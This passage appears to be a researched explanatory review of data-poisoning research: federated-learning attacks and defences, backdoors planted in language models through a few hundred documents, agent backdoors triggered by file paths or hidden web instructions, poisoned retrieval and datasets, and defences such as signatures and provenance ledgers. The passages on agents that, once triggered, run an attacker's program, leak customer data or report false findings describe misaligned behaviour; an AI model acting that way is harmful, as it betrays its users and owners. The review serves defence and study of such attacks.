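| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 91.5% | 75.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 89.0% | 69.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 90.1% | 42.4% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 88.4% | 29.1% |
| MultiKrum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 92.7% | 32.5% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 95.3% | 22.2% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 94.2% | 18.8% |

The last two columns include label flipping and backdoors, some of which also manipulate the update. Under plain averaging, the model still classified about nine in ten digits correctly, but it gave the attacker's chosen output on three quarters of the targeted inputs. Norm bounding, which Shejwalkar and colleagues found sufficient against untargeted attacks on phones, made almost no difference here. A backdoor affects so few inputs that an update of ordinary length can introduce it.

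Krum and MultiKrum, by contrast, blocked many backdoors but did slightly worse than plain averaging against model poisoning on MNIST. A consortium therefore has to decide which kind of attack worries it more, unless it has the clean dataset that FLTrust requires.

Differences between participants' data hurt most defences, as expected from the theorems of Allouah and colleagues. With one of the two training methods, the median kept 91.9% accuracy on MNIST under model poisoning when participants had similar data, but only 52.3% when they did not. FLTrust's accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 88.3%. Krum let through 11.7% of targeted inputs when the data were similar and 39.0% when they differed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust when participants' data differ, as they normally do for banks and hospitals.

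Simple attacks often beat sophisticated ones. Planting ordinary triggered images succeeded on 73 to 74% of triggered inputs on average, whereas Neurotoxin's success rate was 52% on MNIST and 26% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, sending random noise reduced accuracy more than the "A Little Is Enough" attack did. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the complex attacks having many settings that need adjusting for each model. A benchmark that runs every attack in thousands of combinations can't tune each one carefully, so its results probably understate what an attacker could achieve with months to prepare for a single target.

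### XFED: attackers who never communicate

Many strong attacks assume that the attackers exchange information and coordinate their updates. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) asked whether attackers who don't communicate can do as much damage. In their attack, each compromised participant computes an honest update and then shifts it in the opposite direction. To estimate how large a shift the coordinator will accept, the participant measures how much the shared model changed between earlier rounds, because honest updates probably differ from one another by a similar amount. The participant doesn't need to know which aggregation rule the coordinator uses.

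Mouri and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets, usually with 20% of participants as attackers and with everyone taking part in every round. The table shows accuracy before and after the stronger of the attack's two versions. The CIFAR-10 test had 50 participants.

| Rule | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, XFED | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 95.0% | 13.6% | 86.5% | 10.0% |
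| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 79.5% | 80.4% | 29.2% |
| Median | 94.6% | 82.4% | 82.4% | 56.3% |
| MultiKrum | 94.6% | 82.1% | 81.6% | 59.6% |
| FLAME | 93.3% | 14.1% | 84.3% | 16.7% |
| FLTrust | 95.5% | 88.1% | 80.2% | 71.4% |

Both datasets have ten classes, so plain averaging did little or no better than guessing. FLAME, one of the better defences in FLPoison, failed as well. On MNIST, FLAME and four other defences failed when just 5% of participants were attackers. FLTrust held up best, even with 30% attackers, but it depends heavily on the clean data. In a test on shopping records, its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when the clean dataset contained too many examples of some classes and too few of others. For a coordinator without clean data, Mouri and colleagues recommend MultiKrum if fewer than 20% of participants are attackers.

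Mouri and colleagues explicitly disagree with Shejwalkar and colleagues about plain averaging, but the two teams measured different things. Mouri and colleagues averaged the accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds, so a late collapse would count in full. They also assumed far more attackers. When they tested 50,000 participants and picked 500 per round, a 20% share of attackers meant about 100 in every round, so random selection could not keep them out.

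They call coordinated attacks unrealistic in cross-silo training (training between organisations), because an attacker would have to break into several well-protected networks. This is hard to reconcile with their experiments, most of which are cross-silo. Compromising 20% of 50 organisations means breaking into ten of them, whether or not the attackers communicate. The scenario they describe in detail is malware on phones.

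This objection does not apply to a small consortium. With five banks, 20% is a single bank, so the attacker would not need to coordinate with anyone. An attacker might also reach several banks at once through a tampered update to their shared training software, a route that Mouri and colleagues mention for phones.

### EnCAgg: starting from known honest participants

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a defence for a coordinator that knows at least two participants to be honest but has no clean data of its own.

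1. The coordinator reduces each update to two numbers, chosen to capture the largest differences between updates, and treats them as a point on a flat map.
2. It uses a distance between trusted participants' points to decide how close two points must be to count as neighbours.
3. It groups neighbouring points, keeps the group that contains the trusted participants or lies nearest to them, and sets isolated points aside.
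4. A small neural network adds artificial points around the edge of that group. They act as stepping stones, so that an honest participant with unusual data can still join the group.
5. The coordinator repeats the grouping, discards the artificial points and averages the real updates that remain in the group.

The experiments used 20 participants on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 50 on a news-recommendation task. Up to 10% or 60% of participants were malicious, and these switched between honest and false updates to make detection harder. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the "A Little Is Enough" attack.

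| Rule | No attack | Up to 10% malicious | Up to 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0% | 37.1% | 16.8% |
| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 16.5% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 17.2% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 20.2% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.7% |

A rule can work even when most participants are malicious if the coordinator knows that two participants are honest. The proof that attackers must stay below half assumes that the coordinator cannot tell which group is honest, and the two known participants remove that ambiguity. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also designed an attack against EnCAgg, in which false updates look normal on the two-dimensional map but deviate in the dimensions that the map leaves out. EnCAgg still reached 94.7% accuracy with 60% malicious participants, while the other rules in that test scored between 70 and 76%. This result is encouraging, but designers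 have little incentive to break their own defence, and an independent team might find a stronger attack.

The artificial points, the most original part of the design, contributed little. On the news task with 10% malicious participants, removing the artificial points lowered performance by only about 0.1 points. The tests covered only attacks that make the model worse in general, so it is unclear whether EnCAgg stops backdoors.

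Five banks could not use the defence with the published settings, because a group forms only around a point with at least five neighbours, and one of the five banks may be the attacker. They could lower the minimum number of neighbours, but they would still have to agree on which two banks to trust. If one of the two trusted banks is compromised, the coordinator will measure everyone else against an attacker.

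### One attack, three results

All three recent studies tested "A Little Is Enough" on the same two datasets, and their results differ more than any defence could explain.

| Study | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLPoison, average over all rules | 95.1% | 57.6% | 71.2% | 70.1% |
| XFED, plain averaging, 20% attackers | 95.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% | 47.6% |
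| EnCAgg, plain averaging, up to 10% attackers | 99.4% | 97.4% | 82.0% | 37.1% |

In FLPoison the attack was harmful on MNIST and nearly harmless on CIFAR-10, while the other two studies found the reverse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suspect that the attack's standard formula produced too small a shift for CIFAR-10 in their tests. FLTrust's results also vary between studies. On CIFAR-10, this attack lowered its accuracy by about 9 points in the XFED experiments, where 20% of participants were attackers, but by 24 points in the EnCAgg experiments, where at most 10% were.

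Results like these are good evidence that an attack can work, but not that a defence will hold in a different system. Most come from experiments on small pictures divided among simulated participants, and Zeng and colleagues warn that researchers still test many financial defences on simplified benchmarks. The five banks would learn more from a trial on artificial payments, in which one bank plays the attacker and tries to get a particular kind of fraud approved without the others noticing.

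## Experiments on poisoning the data of language models and agents

Developers train language models on text from millions of websites, so an attacker may be able to poison one just by publishing text where a developer might collect it, without joining a consortium or stealing a bank's credentials. For a long time, the amount of training data seemed to protect these models. Earlier experiments had given attackers 0.1% of a language model's training text. For a model that learns from hundreds of billions of words, an attacker would have to write and plant hundreds of millions of words to reach that share.

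### 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as the training set grows. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the amount that makes the best use of a given computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each of these eight training sets and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

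A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To test this, Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means each token is as hard to guess as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. An increase of 50 was enough to make the text visibly worse.

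The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up a tiny share of the training data, and that share was smaller for larger models.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
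| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Doubling the clean data for a model of fixed size made little difference to the backdoor. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which might have hidden the effect of diluting the poisoned data, but if that were the whole explanation, the extra clean data should have weakened the backdoor.

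A second set of experiments used a subtler backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The only notable exception was that each example was less effective when many were packed into the same training step. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour. This would rarely hinder an attacker whose documents are scattered at random through a huge training set.

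The figure of 250 documents is specific to this experiment. Souly and colleagues tried only three doses, so the threshold for making a model write gibberish lies between 100 and 250 documents, and their largest model is small by current standards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that writing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than stealing data, so the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Getting the documents into a training set also takes work. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an attacker would have to leave comments on 100,000 to a million web pages.

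### Fine-tuning, and what clean training removes

Few banks or hospitals train a language model from scratch. They are more likely to fine-tune an existing one on a few thousand examples of their own. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the requests contained a trigger. When they varied the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the number of harmless ones.

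They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the attack success rate above 80%, whether the set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5 to 9% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest. According to a formula they fitted to these results, a set 100 times as large requires only about five more poisoned examples, though other formulas might fit equally well. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a much larger effect. In sets of 1,000 examples, raising it sixteenfold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

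Pooling data therefore does little to dilute the effect of poisoned examples. If one of five banks adds 100 poisoned examples to a shared fine-tuning set, the clean examples from the other four will probably not cancel out the effect.

Clean examples are more useful against a backdoor if they come after the poisoned ones. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean ones afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Pythia's backdoor also faded slowly during at least 1,700 further steps of clean training, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

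They then imitated safety training with examples that taught the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in Pythia. This is encouraging, but the trainers knew which behaviour the attacker had planted and wrote examples against it, whereas a bank that suspects a backdoor would not know what to train against. Souly and colleagues also did not put their gibberish models through realistic safety training, so their main experiment does not show whether such a backdoor would reach a finished product.

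### Why average error misses a backdoor

These results seem to contradict the theorems on learning from corrupted data. Kearns and Li's theorems imply that a learner can in principle keep its error below 5% while an attacker controls 1.25% of its examples. That is almost 8,000 times the share of the largest training set that the 250 poisoned documents made up.

But the theorem limits only the average error, which a backdoor on rare inputs hardly changes, whether in a language model or a fraud model. For the same reason, benchmark scores do not reveal such a backdoor. Pythia answered 68.5% of a set of school science questions correctly before the poisoning and 68.7% after it, and none of its scores on the eight tests that Souly and colleagues ran changed by more than one percentage point.

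The proof behind the limit may explain why so few documents are enough. In the example of gift cards and hotel deposits, the attacker had to add one false example for every honest example of one kind of fraud. A rarer target takes fewer false examples, and a trigger that no honest writer uses has no honest examples to match. In the largest training set, clean tokens outnumbered poisoned ones by more than 600,000 to one, but all 250 documents that contained the trigger were the attacker's, and adding more clean text would not change that.

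This argument does not predict how many examples a model needs to learn a new pattern. That threshold depends on the training method and the pattern, and so far researchers can only measure it.

### False medical claims without a trigger

An attacker may also want a model to repeat a falsehood to everyone who asks. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and others added medical misinformation to The Pile, a public collection of training text. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens made the resulting models more likely to spread medical errors, although they scored as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. In one test, the researchers replaced a million of 100 billion tokens with false claims about vaccines. This took about 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, and raised harmful content in the model's answers by 4.8%.

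This effect is much weaker than the one Souly and colleagues got with an eighth as many documents. The difference makes sense, because the rest of the training data contain other material about vaccines that can counteract the false claims, but nothing that counteracts a secret trigger. For the same reason, the poisoning rate probably matters more here than the number of articles. A training set of two trillion tokens would need 40,000 articles to reach the same share, which would cost only $100 at the same price.

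Misinformation is easier to discover than a backdoor, because a tester can ask the model about the affected topic, such as vaccines. But the tester has to think of that topic, and a general benchmark of medical knowledge will not identify it. A hospital choosing a model should therefore test it on questions where a wrong answer would harm its patients.

### From gibberish to commands

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because software carries out what the model writes. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that makes an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so one planted command gives lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine.

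The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types computer commands. This took three stages: imitating good examples, learning which of two answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

One version of the poison consisted of fake conversations in which an assistant answered the trigger with the malicious command. The other consisted of ordinary-looking technical notes, such as descriptions of software fixes, that stated the rule as a fact. The notes worked far better. Hu and colleagues suggest that the conversations teach the model a habit that clean training overwrites, while the notes teach it a belief that clean training never corrects. The notes are also harder to filter out because they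 do not look like conversations with an agent.

They also compared two triggers: a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, and any file path containing the name of a particular company. The table shows the results for the technical notes after all the clean training. An attack counted as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at the same prompt produced the command.

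| Parameters | Company name in a file path | Rare punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean agents on ordinary tasks. The file-path trigger is the more worrying of the two because the victim supplies it. It also worked on paths that did not appear in the poisoned data. An attacker who wanted to harm one bank could choose that bank's name as the trigger and wait for its staff to use the agent on their own files.

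Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is in a single use. A success rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts is compatible with a success rate per attempt as low as 8%. Hu and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This argument is fair for a tool used by thousands of people, but less so for an agent that runs a few times a day under supervision.

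The dose was also much larger than in the gibberish experiment, at roughly half a million documents. Hu and colleagues then tried lower doses in single runs with the rare punctuation. The 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 0.8% of prompts when 0.01% of the training data was poisoned, and on 1.4% when 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, was poisoned. The difference between these two rates is probably noise, since a smaller dose is very unlikely to work better. Even with 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the backdoor almost never worked. The absolute number of documents an attacker needs seems to depend heavily on what the model has to learn and on how much training follows.

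The rise with model size also calls for caution, because Hu and colleagues trained all three models on the same 100 billion tokens. They did not test whether the larger amount of clean data that developers normally give a larger model would weaken this backdoor. Their results do give less reason to expect that ordinary later training will remove a backdoor. The attack success rate of the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger was 92.0% after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. None of those stages addressed the planted command, whereas the safety training that Souly and colleagues imitated directly targeted the planted behaviour.

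### Poisoned traces and ready-made models

Companies that build agents often fine-tune them on traces, which are records of what an agent saw and did at each step of a task. They may buy these traces, download them, or produce them by letting a stronger model work on real websites. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), based mostly at the software company ServiceNow, tested three ways a supplier or an outsider could use this process to plant a backdoor. They used one benchmark in which agents use tools to serve retail and airline customers and another in which agents carry out tasks on websites. In both, the backdoor made the agent send private information to the attacker's server.

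| Route | Customer-service agent | Web agent |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier provides poisoned traces | 97.1% success with 100 poisoned examples | 99.1% with 454 |
| A supplier provides a backdoored model, which the customer fine-tunes on clean data | above 90% | 100% |
| An outsider hides instructions where a stronger model records the traces | 100% with 200 | 91.7% with 1,242 |

In the customer-service agent, the backdoor never worked with 40 poisoned examples added to about 4,000 clean ones, worked 1% of the time with 80, and worked almost always with 100. In the web agent, the backdoor needed at least 225 poisoned examples among roughly 45,000. Boisvert and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data within either benchmark, so these results don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters more for agents. The kind of trigger also mattered. When 5% of the examples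 were poisoned, a natural-looking label hidden in the web page triggered the backdoor 98.2% of the time, but a random-looking string of similar length did so only 8.4% of the time.

Fine-tuning on poisoned traces still made the agents better at their tasks. A company that compared an agent before and after training would see an improvement and have a reason to buy more from the same supplier. Reinforcement learning also failed to stop the attack. When Boisvert and colleagues rewarded a poisoned customer-service agent for completing tasks, its task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. Rewarding task completion could not discourage the leak because an agent can send out a customer's details and still complete the order.

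Backdoors faded in the experiments of Souly and colleagues but persisted in those of Boisvert and colleagues, probably in part because Souly and colleagues used up to 100,000 clean examples, while the customer-service agent received no more than 5,000. Boisvert and colleagues also started from models whose training data had been 25 or 50% poisoned. A seller of traces could hardly poison that much unnoticed, but someone who supplies a finished model can poison any share of the data, because the customer never sees it. A few thousand clean examples are therefore a poor remedy for a model from a doubtful source.

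In the last of the three routes, the attacker puts hidden instructions on a website without ever touching the training data. The stronger model follows them while recording traces, and the company trains its own agent on those traces. The same instructions later act as the trigger. Before this training, they worked on the customer-service agent 17% of the time and on the web agent 41% of the time. Training on the poisoned traces made them work almost every time. General-purpose safety filters missed most of the poisoned examples, and even the one that caught 69% of them on the web benchmark would have left more than 370, well above the threshold of 225.

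Coding agents are an attractive target because they already have permission to run programs. Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in the post *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can both let an attacker run code on a developer's machine. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes backdoors for models that run inside coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. These backdoors delete the project folder, leak every command the developer types, or open a connection that lets the attacker in. The experiments used models small enough to run on ordinary computers, since those are the ones people download from strangers.

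A supplier of finished models may not need poisoned data to tamper with them. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can give a capable agent a hidden command, although advanced agents can find such edits.

Some attempts have failed. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tested whether a poisoned benchmark could teach bad habits to agents that rewrite their own tools to score better on it. One benchmark did lead them to adopt an unsafe way of loading files even where the safe way would have been enough. A more ambitious one, meant to make them write code that leaks data, was hard to carry out on all three platforms tested. Neither of the two models built tools that added the leak by default, though one, Qwen3.5-397B, twice built a tool that copied the leak, but only when the code it was working on already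 contained it. Behaviour that a programmer might reasonably mistake for good practice seems easier to plant this way than behaviour that openly steals data.

### Files that surround the model

A downloaded model usually comes with a wrapper script, which assembles prompts and formats answers, and a configuration file, which stores its settings. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) showed how a malicious developer can hide a backdoor in these two files. Despite the name, the attack does not poison data or change the model's parameters. It is relevant here because a bank that downloads a model takes all the files from the same supplier.

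Their wrapper contains an innocent-looking marker, and the configuration file contains two codes. One code is computed from the marker with a secret key, and the other is a hash of the wrapper's text. Each time the wrapper runs, it recalculates both codes. If both match, it changes the model's answer before the user sees it, for example by adding a sentence. If someone has edited the wrapper in any meaningful way, the codes no longer match and it leaves the answer unchanged. A reviewer who looks at only one of the files finds no readable trigger.

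Arif and colleagues tried this on fifteen open and closed models, but the choice of model should make little difference because the wrapper acts after the model has finished. The attack also has a practical weakness, which is that the secret key is not in the published files and has to be present in the settings of the running system. The attacker therefore needs some influence over how the victim sets up the tampered bundle, as well as the ability to publish it.

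Even so, a bank could check that a model's parameters are exactly the ones the developer released and still run a manipulated system. Arif and colleagues recommend verifying the wrapper too and propose a small program that does this while the model is in use. Ordinary code review would also help if the reviewer reads the script and the configuration file together.

### Documents that a model looks up

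If a system uses retrieval, an attacker can poison it without altering its training data, by planting documents where the system will search. PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and others published in 2024, was an early demonstration. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then writes texts that resemble the question closely enough for the search to return them and that lead the model to the false answer. When five such texts per question were added to a collection of millions, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time.

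The size of the collection gives little protection here either. The search passes only a handful of documents to the model, so the attacker needs to get just a few into the top results, even if the collection holds millions. The attack in PoisonedRAG required the attacker to guess the question in advance and to have write access to the collection that the system searched. For the agent that helps a bank's fraud investigators, a supplier with write access to the merchant database would meet the second condition, and could easily guess the question "Is this merchant legitimate?"

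### Corrupted datasets for research agents

Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, dropped both requirements. They imagined an attacker who downloads a public dataset, changes it to support a false conclusion and uploads the altered copy to an open platform. Honest researchers then ask their AI agents a question in the dataset's field. Some agents find the altered copy, analyse it correctly and report a false result.

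The experiment covered five topics, including discrimination in hiring, immigration and birth rates, and the safety of driverless cars. For each topic, Gyevnár and colleagues made one dataset that contradicted the finding of the original data and another that exaggerated it. For example, the original records of traffic stops in Philadelphia ended in 2018, so the researchers invented records up to 2024 in which the share of Black drivers rose or fell. Each dataset came with a description that argued for the false conclusion. None of the files contained hidden instructions to the agent.

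One member of the team corrupted the data, and another independently wrote the research prompts, which never mentioned a dataset. To avoid spreading false data, the team kept the altered copies in private storage and modified the platforms' responses so that the copies appeared public to the agents. They tested three agents with three prompts per topic and two versions of each dataset, repeating each combination five times, for a total of 450 runs.

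The agents retrieved the corrupted dataset in 84% of the runs. They presented the false conclusion without any caveat in 49.6%, which Gyevnár and colleagues counted as full success, and noticed the manipulation in only 6%. The attack fully succeeded in 62.0% of runs with Gemini CLI, 55.3% with Claude Code and 31.3% with Codex. The models used in these agents have since been succeeded by newer ones, so the exact rates are somewhat dated. The attack worked about equally well in whichever direction it pushed the conclusion, which suggests that the agents' existing biases do not alone explain its success.

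Finding more data did not reliably correct the error. Some agents retrieved both versions and then criticised the methods behind the genuine one. Some claimed things about the false dataset that its own description did not, such as that the researchers had registered their study in advance. Asking the agent to be critical lowered the success rate but did not improve detection. Gyevnár and colleagues conclude that the wording of a prompt affects which dataset an agent picks, but not whether it recognises a fake.

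The setup probably made the corrupted copies easier to find than they would be in practice, because the agents had a ready-made tool for searching the four platforms that hosted them, while the real web offers many other sources. But the attacker in the experiment did not try to raise the copies' search rankings. Three of the four platforms count downloads by a dataset's own owner, so a real attacker could easily make a fake look popular.

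In another 450 runs, Gyevnár and colleagues tested two countermeasures. When they told the agent to act as a rigorous and honest scientist, the attack still fully succeeded in 16.7% of runs. A more demanding procedure required the agent to look for papers that cite the dataset, examine its popularity, search for statistical oddities, compare it with related data and consider that someone might have poisoned it. With these checks, the attack never fully succeeded. The agents detected the manipulation in 77% of runs but still used the corrupted data in 40%.

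With about 150 runs per condition, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. A more careful attacker would probably do better. Disagreement with other datasets and crude errors, such as impossible values or suspiciously even distributions, most often exposed the fakes. An attacker who knows about the checks can avoid the crude errors and upload several fakes that agree with one another. Comparison with other data then helps only if the agent knows which other sources to trust.

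## Tests of the recommended defences

Checks like the ones that Gyevnár and colleagues gave their research agents also appear in official advice. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US agency wrote with American partners and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, covers the data that go into AI systems. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* (March 2026), a joint publication of Australia, New Zealand and six other countries, also covers ready-made models and software. Between them, the agencies recommend these controls:

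- **Trusted sources:** take data and models from reputable suppliers.
- **Hashes and digital signatures:** detect files that someone altered after the supplier released them.
- **Provenance:** record where data came from and who changed them.
- **Quarantine and testing:** examine outside data and models on an isolated system before using them.
- **Filtering:** remove suspicious records before training.
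- **Ensembles:** train several models on different data and compare their answers.
- **Bills of materials:** list the datasets, models and software that went into a product.

Neither document reports how often these controls stop an attack. Researchers have tested some of them at length, but a supplier's reputation is hard to test. Sherman recommends a "know your supplier" approach, in which organisations also check what protections their suppliers and partners use. This should keep out careless suppliers, but it will do less against a dishonest one with a good product, since the poisoned traces that Boisvert and colleagues tested made agents better at their tasks.

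### Signing one bank's dataset

A digital signature ties the hash of a file to a secret key. Suppose bank 1 sends the other banks a file with two payments, of €260 and €40. A label follows each amount, 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate, so the file reads 260, 1, 40, 0. A toy version of the procedure works like this:

1. Bank 1 multiplies each number by its position in the file and adds the results: 260 + 2 + 120 + 0 = 382. Dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 19, which is the hash.
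2. Bank 1 raises the hash to a secret power, 7, and again takes the remainder after dividing by 33. The result, 13, is the signature, which it sends along with the file.
3. Bank 2 computes the hash of the file it received and gets 19.
4. Bank 2 raises the signature to the power 3, which bank 1 has made public. $13^3$ is 2,197, which leaves a remainder of 19. The two numbers match, so bank 2 accepts the file.

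If someone relabels the fraud as legitimate in transit, bank 2 computes a hash of 17 instead of 19 and rejects the file. An unsigned hash would be weaker, because an attacker who could alter the file could also replace the 19 with a 17. The attacker would need the secret 7 to forge the signature.

In the toy version, anyone can work out the 7 by splitting 33 into 3 × 11, and raising the first payment by €33 leaves the hash unchanged. Real keys of this type use numbers with hundreds of digits, and nobody knows how to make two files with the same hash under a modern hash function. A large quantum computer could split even numbers that long, so the NSA recommends newer signature methods designed to resist one.

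If an insider at bank 1 relabels the fraud before step 1, the hash is 17 and the signature is 8. Bank 2 calculates $8^3 = 512$, which leaves a remainder of 17. This matches the hash, so bank 2 accepts the poisoned dataset even though the cryptography has worked correctly. NCSC-NZ acknowledges that hashes and signatures do not cover changes made before publication.

Hashes are more useful for public datasets that consist of links. If the curator publishes a hash of every linked file, users can discard any file that has changed since, including files that an attacker has placed on a lapsed web domain. Hashes don't help when an attacker edits a Wikipedia page just before the site makes its official copy, because the false text then matches the hash. For such sites, the NSA recommends copying pages in an unpredictable order or holding back new edits until someone has reviewed them. Data collected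 from the open web has no original version to compare with. For this data, the agencies suggest checks such as accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. Poisoning then takes more work, but the check also discards anything that only one honest website has published.

Developers can sign models the same way as datasets. The signature shows that the parameters are the ones the developer released, but not that they are free of backdoors. It should also cover the scripts and settings supplied with the model, where Arif and colleagues hid their attack.

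### Provenance records and bills of materials

NSA recommends keeping a signed, append-only ledger of changes to training data, in which whoever revises a dataset signs the revision. In a common design, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. The agencies advise checking the database before every training run and stopping the run if the check fails.

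A ledger is most useful after someone has discovered an attack. If bank 4 learns that an employee relabelled frauds in March, the ledger shows which records the employee changed and which models need retraining. It can't show that a change was dishonest, because it records a false label and an honest correction in the same way. Content credentials, which are signed notes in a media file about its origin and edits, have the same limit. The agencies point out that these notes can't show on their own whether the content is true.

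A bill of materials serves a similar purpose for finished models. It lists a model's data sources and known limitations, so a bank can find out which of its products contain a dataset that turned out to be poisoned. But it contains only what the supplier declares, and an entry such as "web text" could cover millions of unknown writers. The NSA also suggests asking suppliers to certify that their products contain no known compromised data, but this doesn't protect against poison that nobody has found.

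In its 2026 guidance, NCSC-NZ describes full tracking of a dataset's history as under development and bills of materials for AI as emerging. It refers readers to one existing format, CycloneDX. A bank that asks for such records today will probably find that many suppliers can't provide them.

The same guidance recommends reproducible builds, in which a developer publishes the components and instructions so that customers can build the product themselves and compare hashes. This is hard with AI models because training has to be exactly repeatable. With a large language model, each customer would also have to pay to repeat the whole training run.

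### Quarantine, performance tests and ensembles

Quarantining a download on an isolated computer protects a bank from malicious programs hidden in it. File formats that store only a model's parameters and cannot contain executable code also protect against such programs, and NCSC-NZ notes that these formats rarely have significant drawbacks. Quarantine is much less useful against poisoned data, because the data do no harm until someone trains a model on them.

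The agencies also recommend testing a model's performance before use and at regular intervals. These tests can detect attacks that reduce a model's overall performance, but not backdoors, which leave benchmark scores almost unchanged. NSA advises operators to suspect an attack if performance changes abruptly, and a natural change in the data if it declines slowly. A backdoor that affects a few payments a month would cause neither pattern.

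Comparing several models can reveal more. If one model approves a payment that four models trained on other banks' data flag as fraud, an investigator has reason to look closer. However, this check works only when a payment containing the trigger turns up, and ordinary differences between banks' customers also cause disagreements. Certified voting provides a guarantee for individual decisions, but it needs more training data, as Levine and Feizi's method does.

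### Filters and attackers who plan for them

An anomaly detector measures how far each record is from typical and removes the most unusual ones. If payments average €80 with a standard deviation of €60, a simple filter might remove every payment over €260, which is three standard deviations above the average. An attacker who knows the rule will use payments of €250. Real filters combine many features, but an attacker with a copy of the filter can test poisoned records against it in advance.

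In fraud detection, filtering out unusual records can also remove frauds, because frauds are themselves unusual. In the five-bank simulation, a filter that removed the most unusual 1% of payments would discard 2,000 from each bank, which could include all of that bank's 1,000 to 1,200 frauds.

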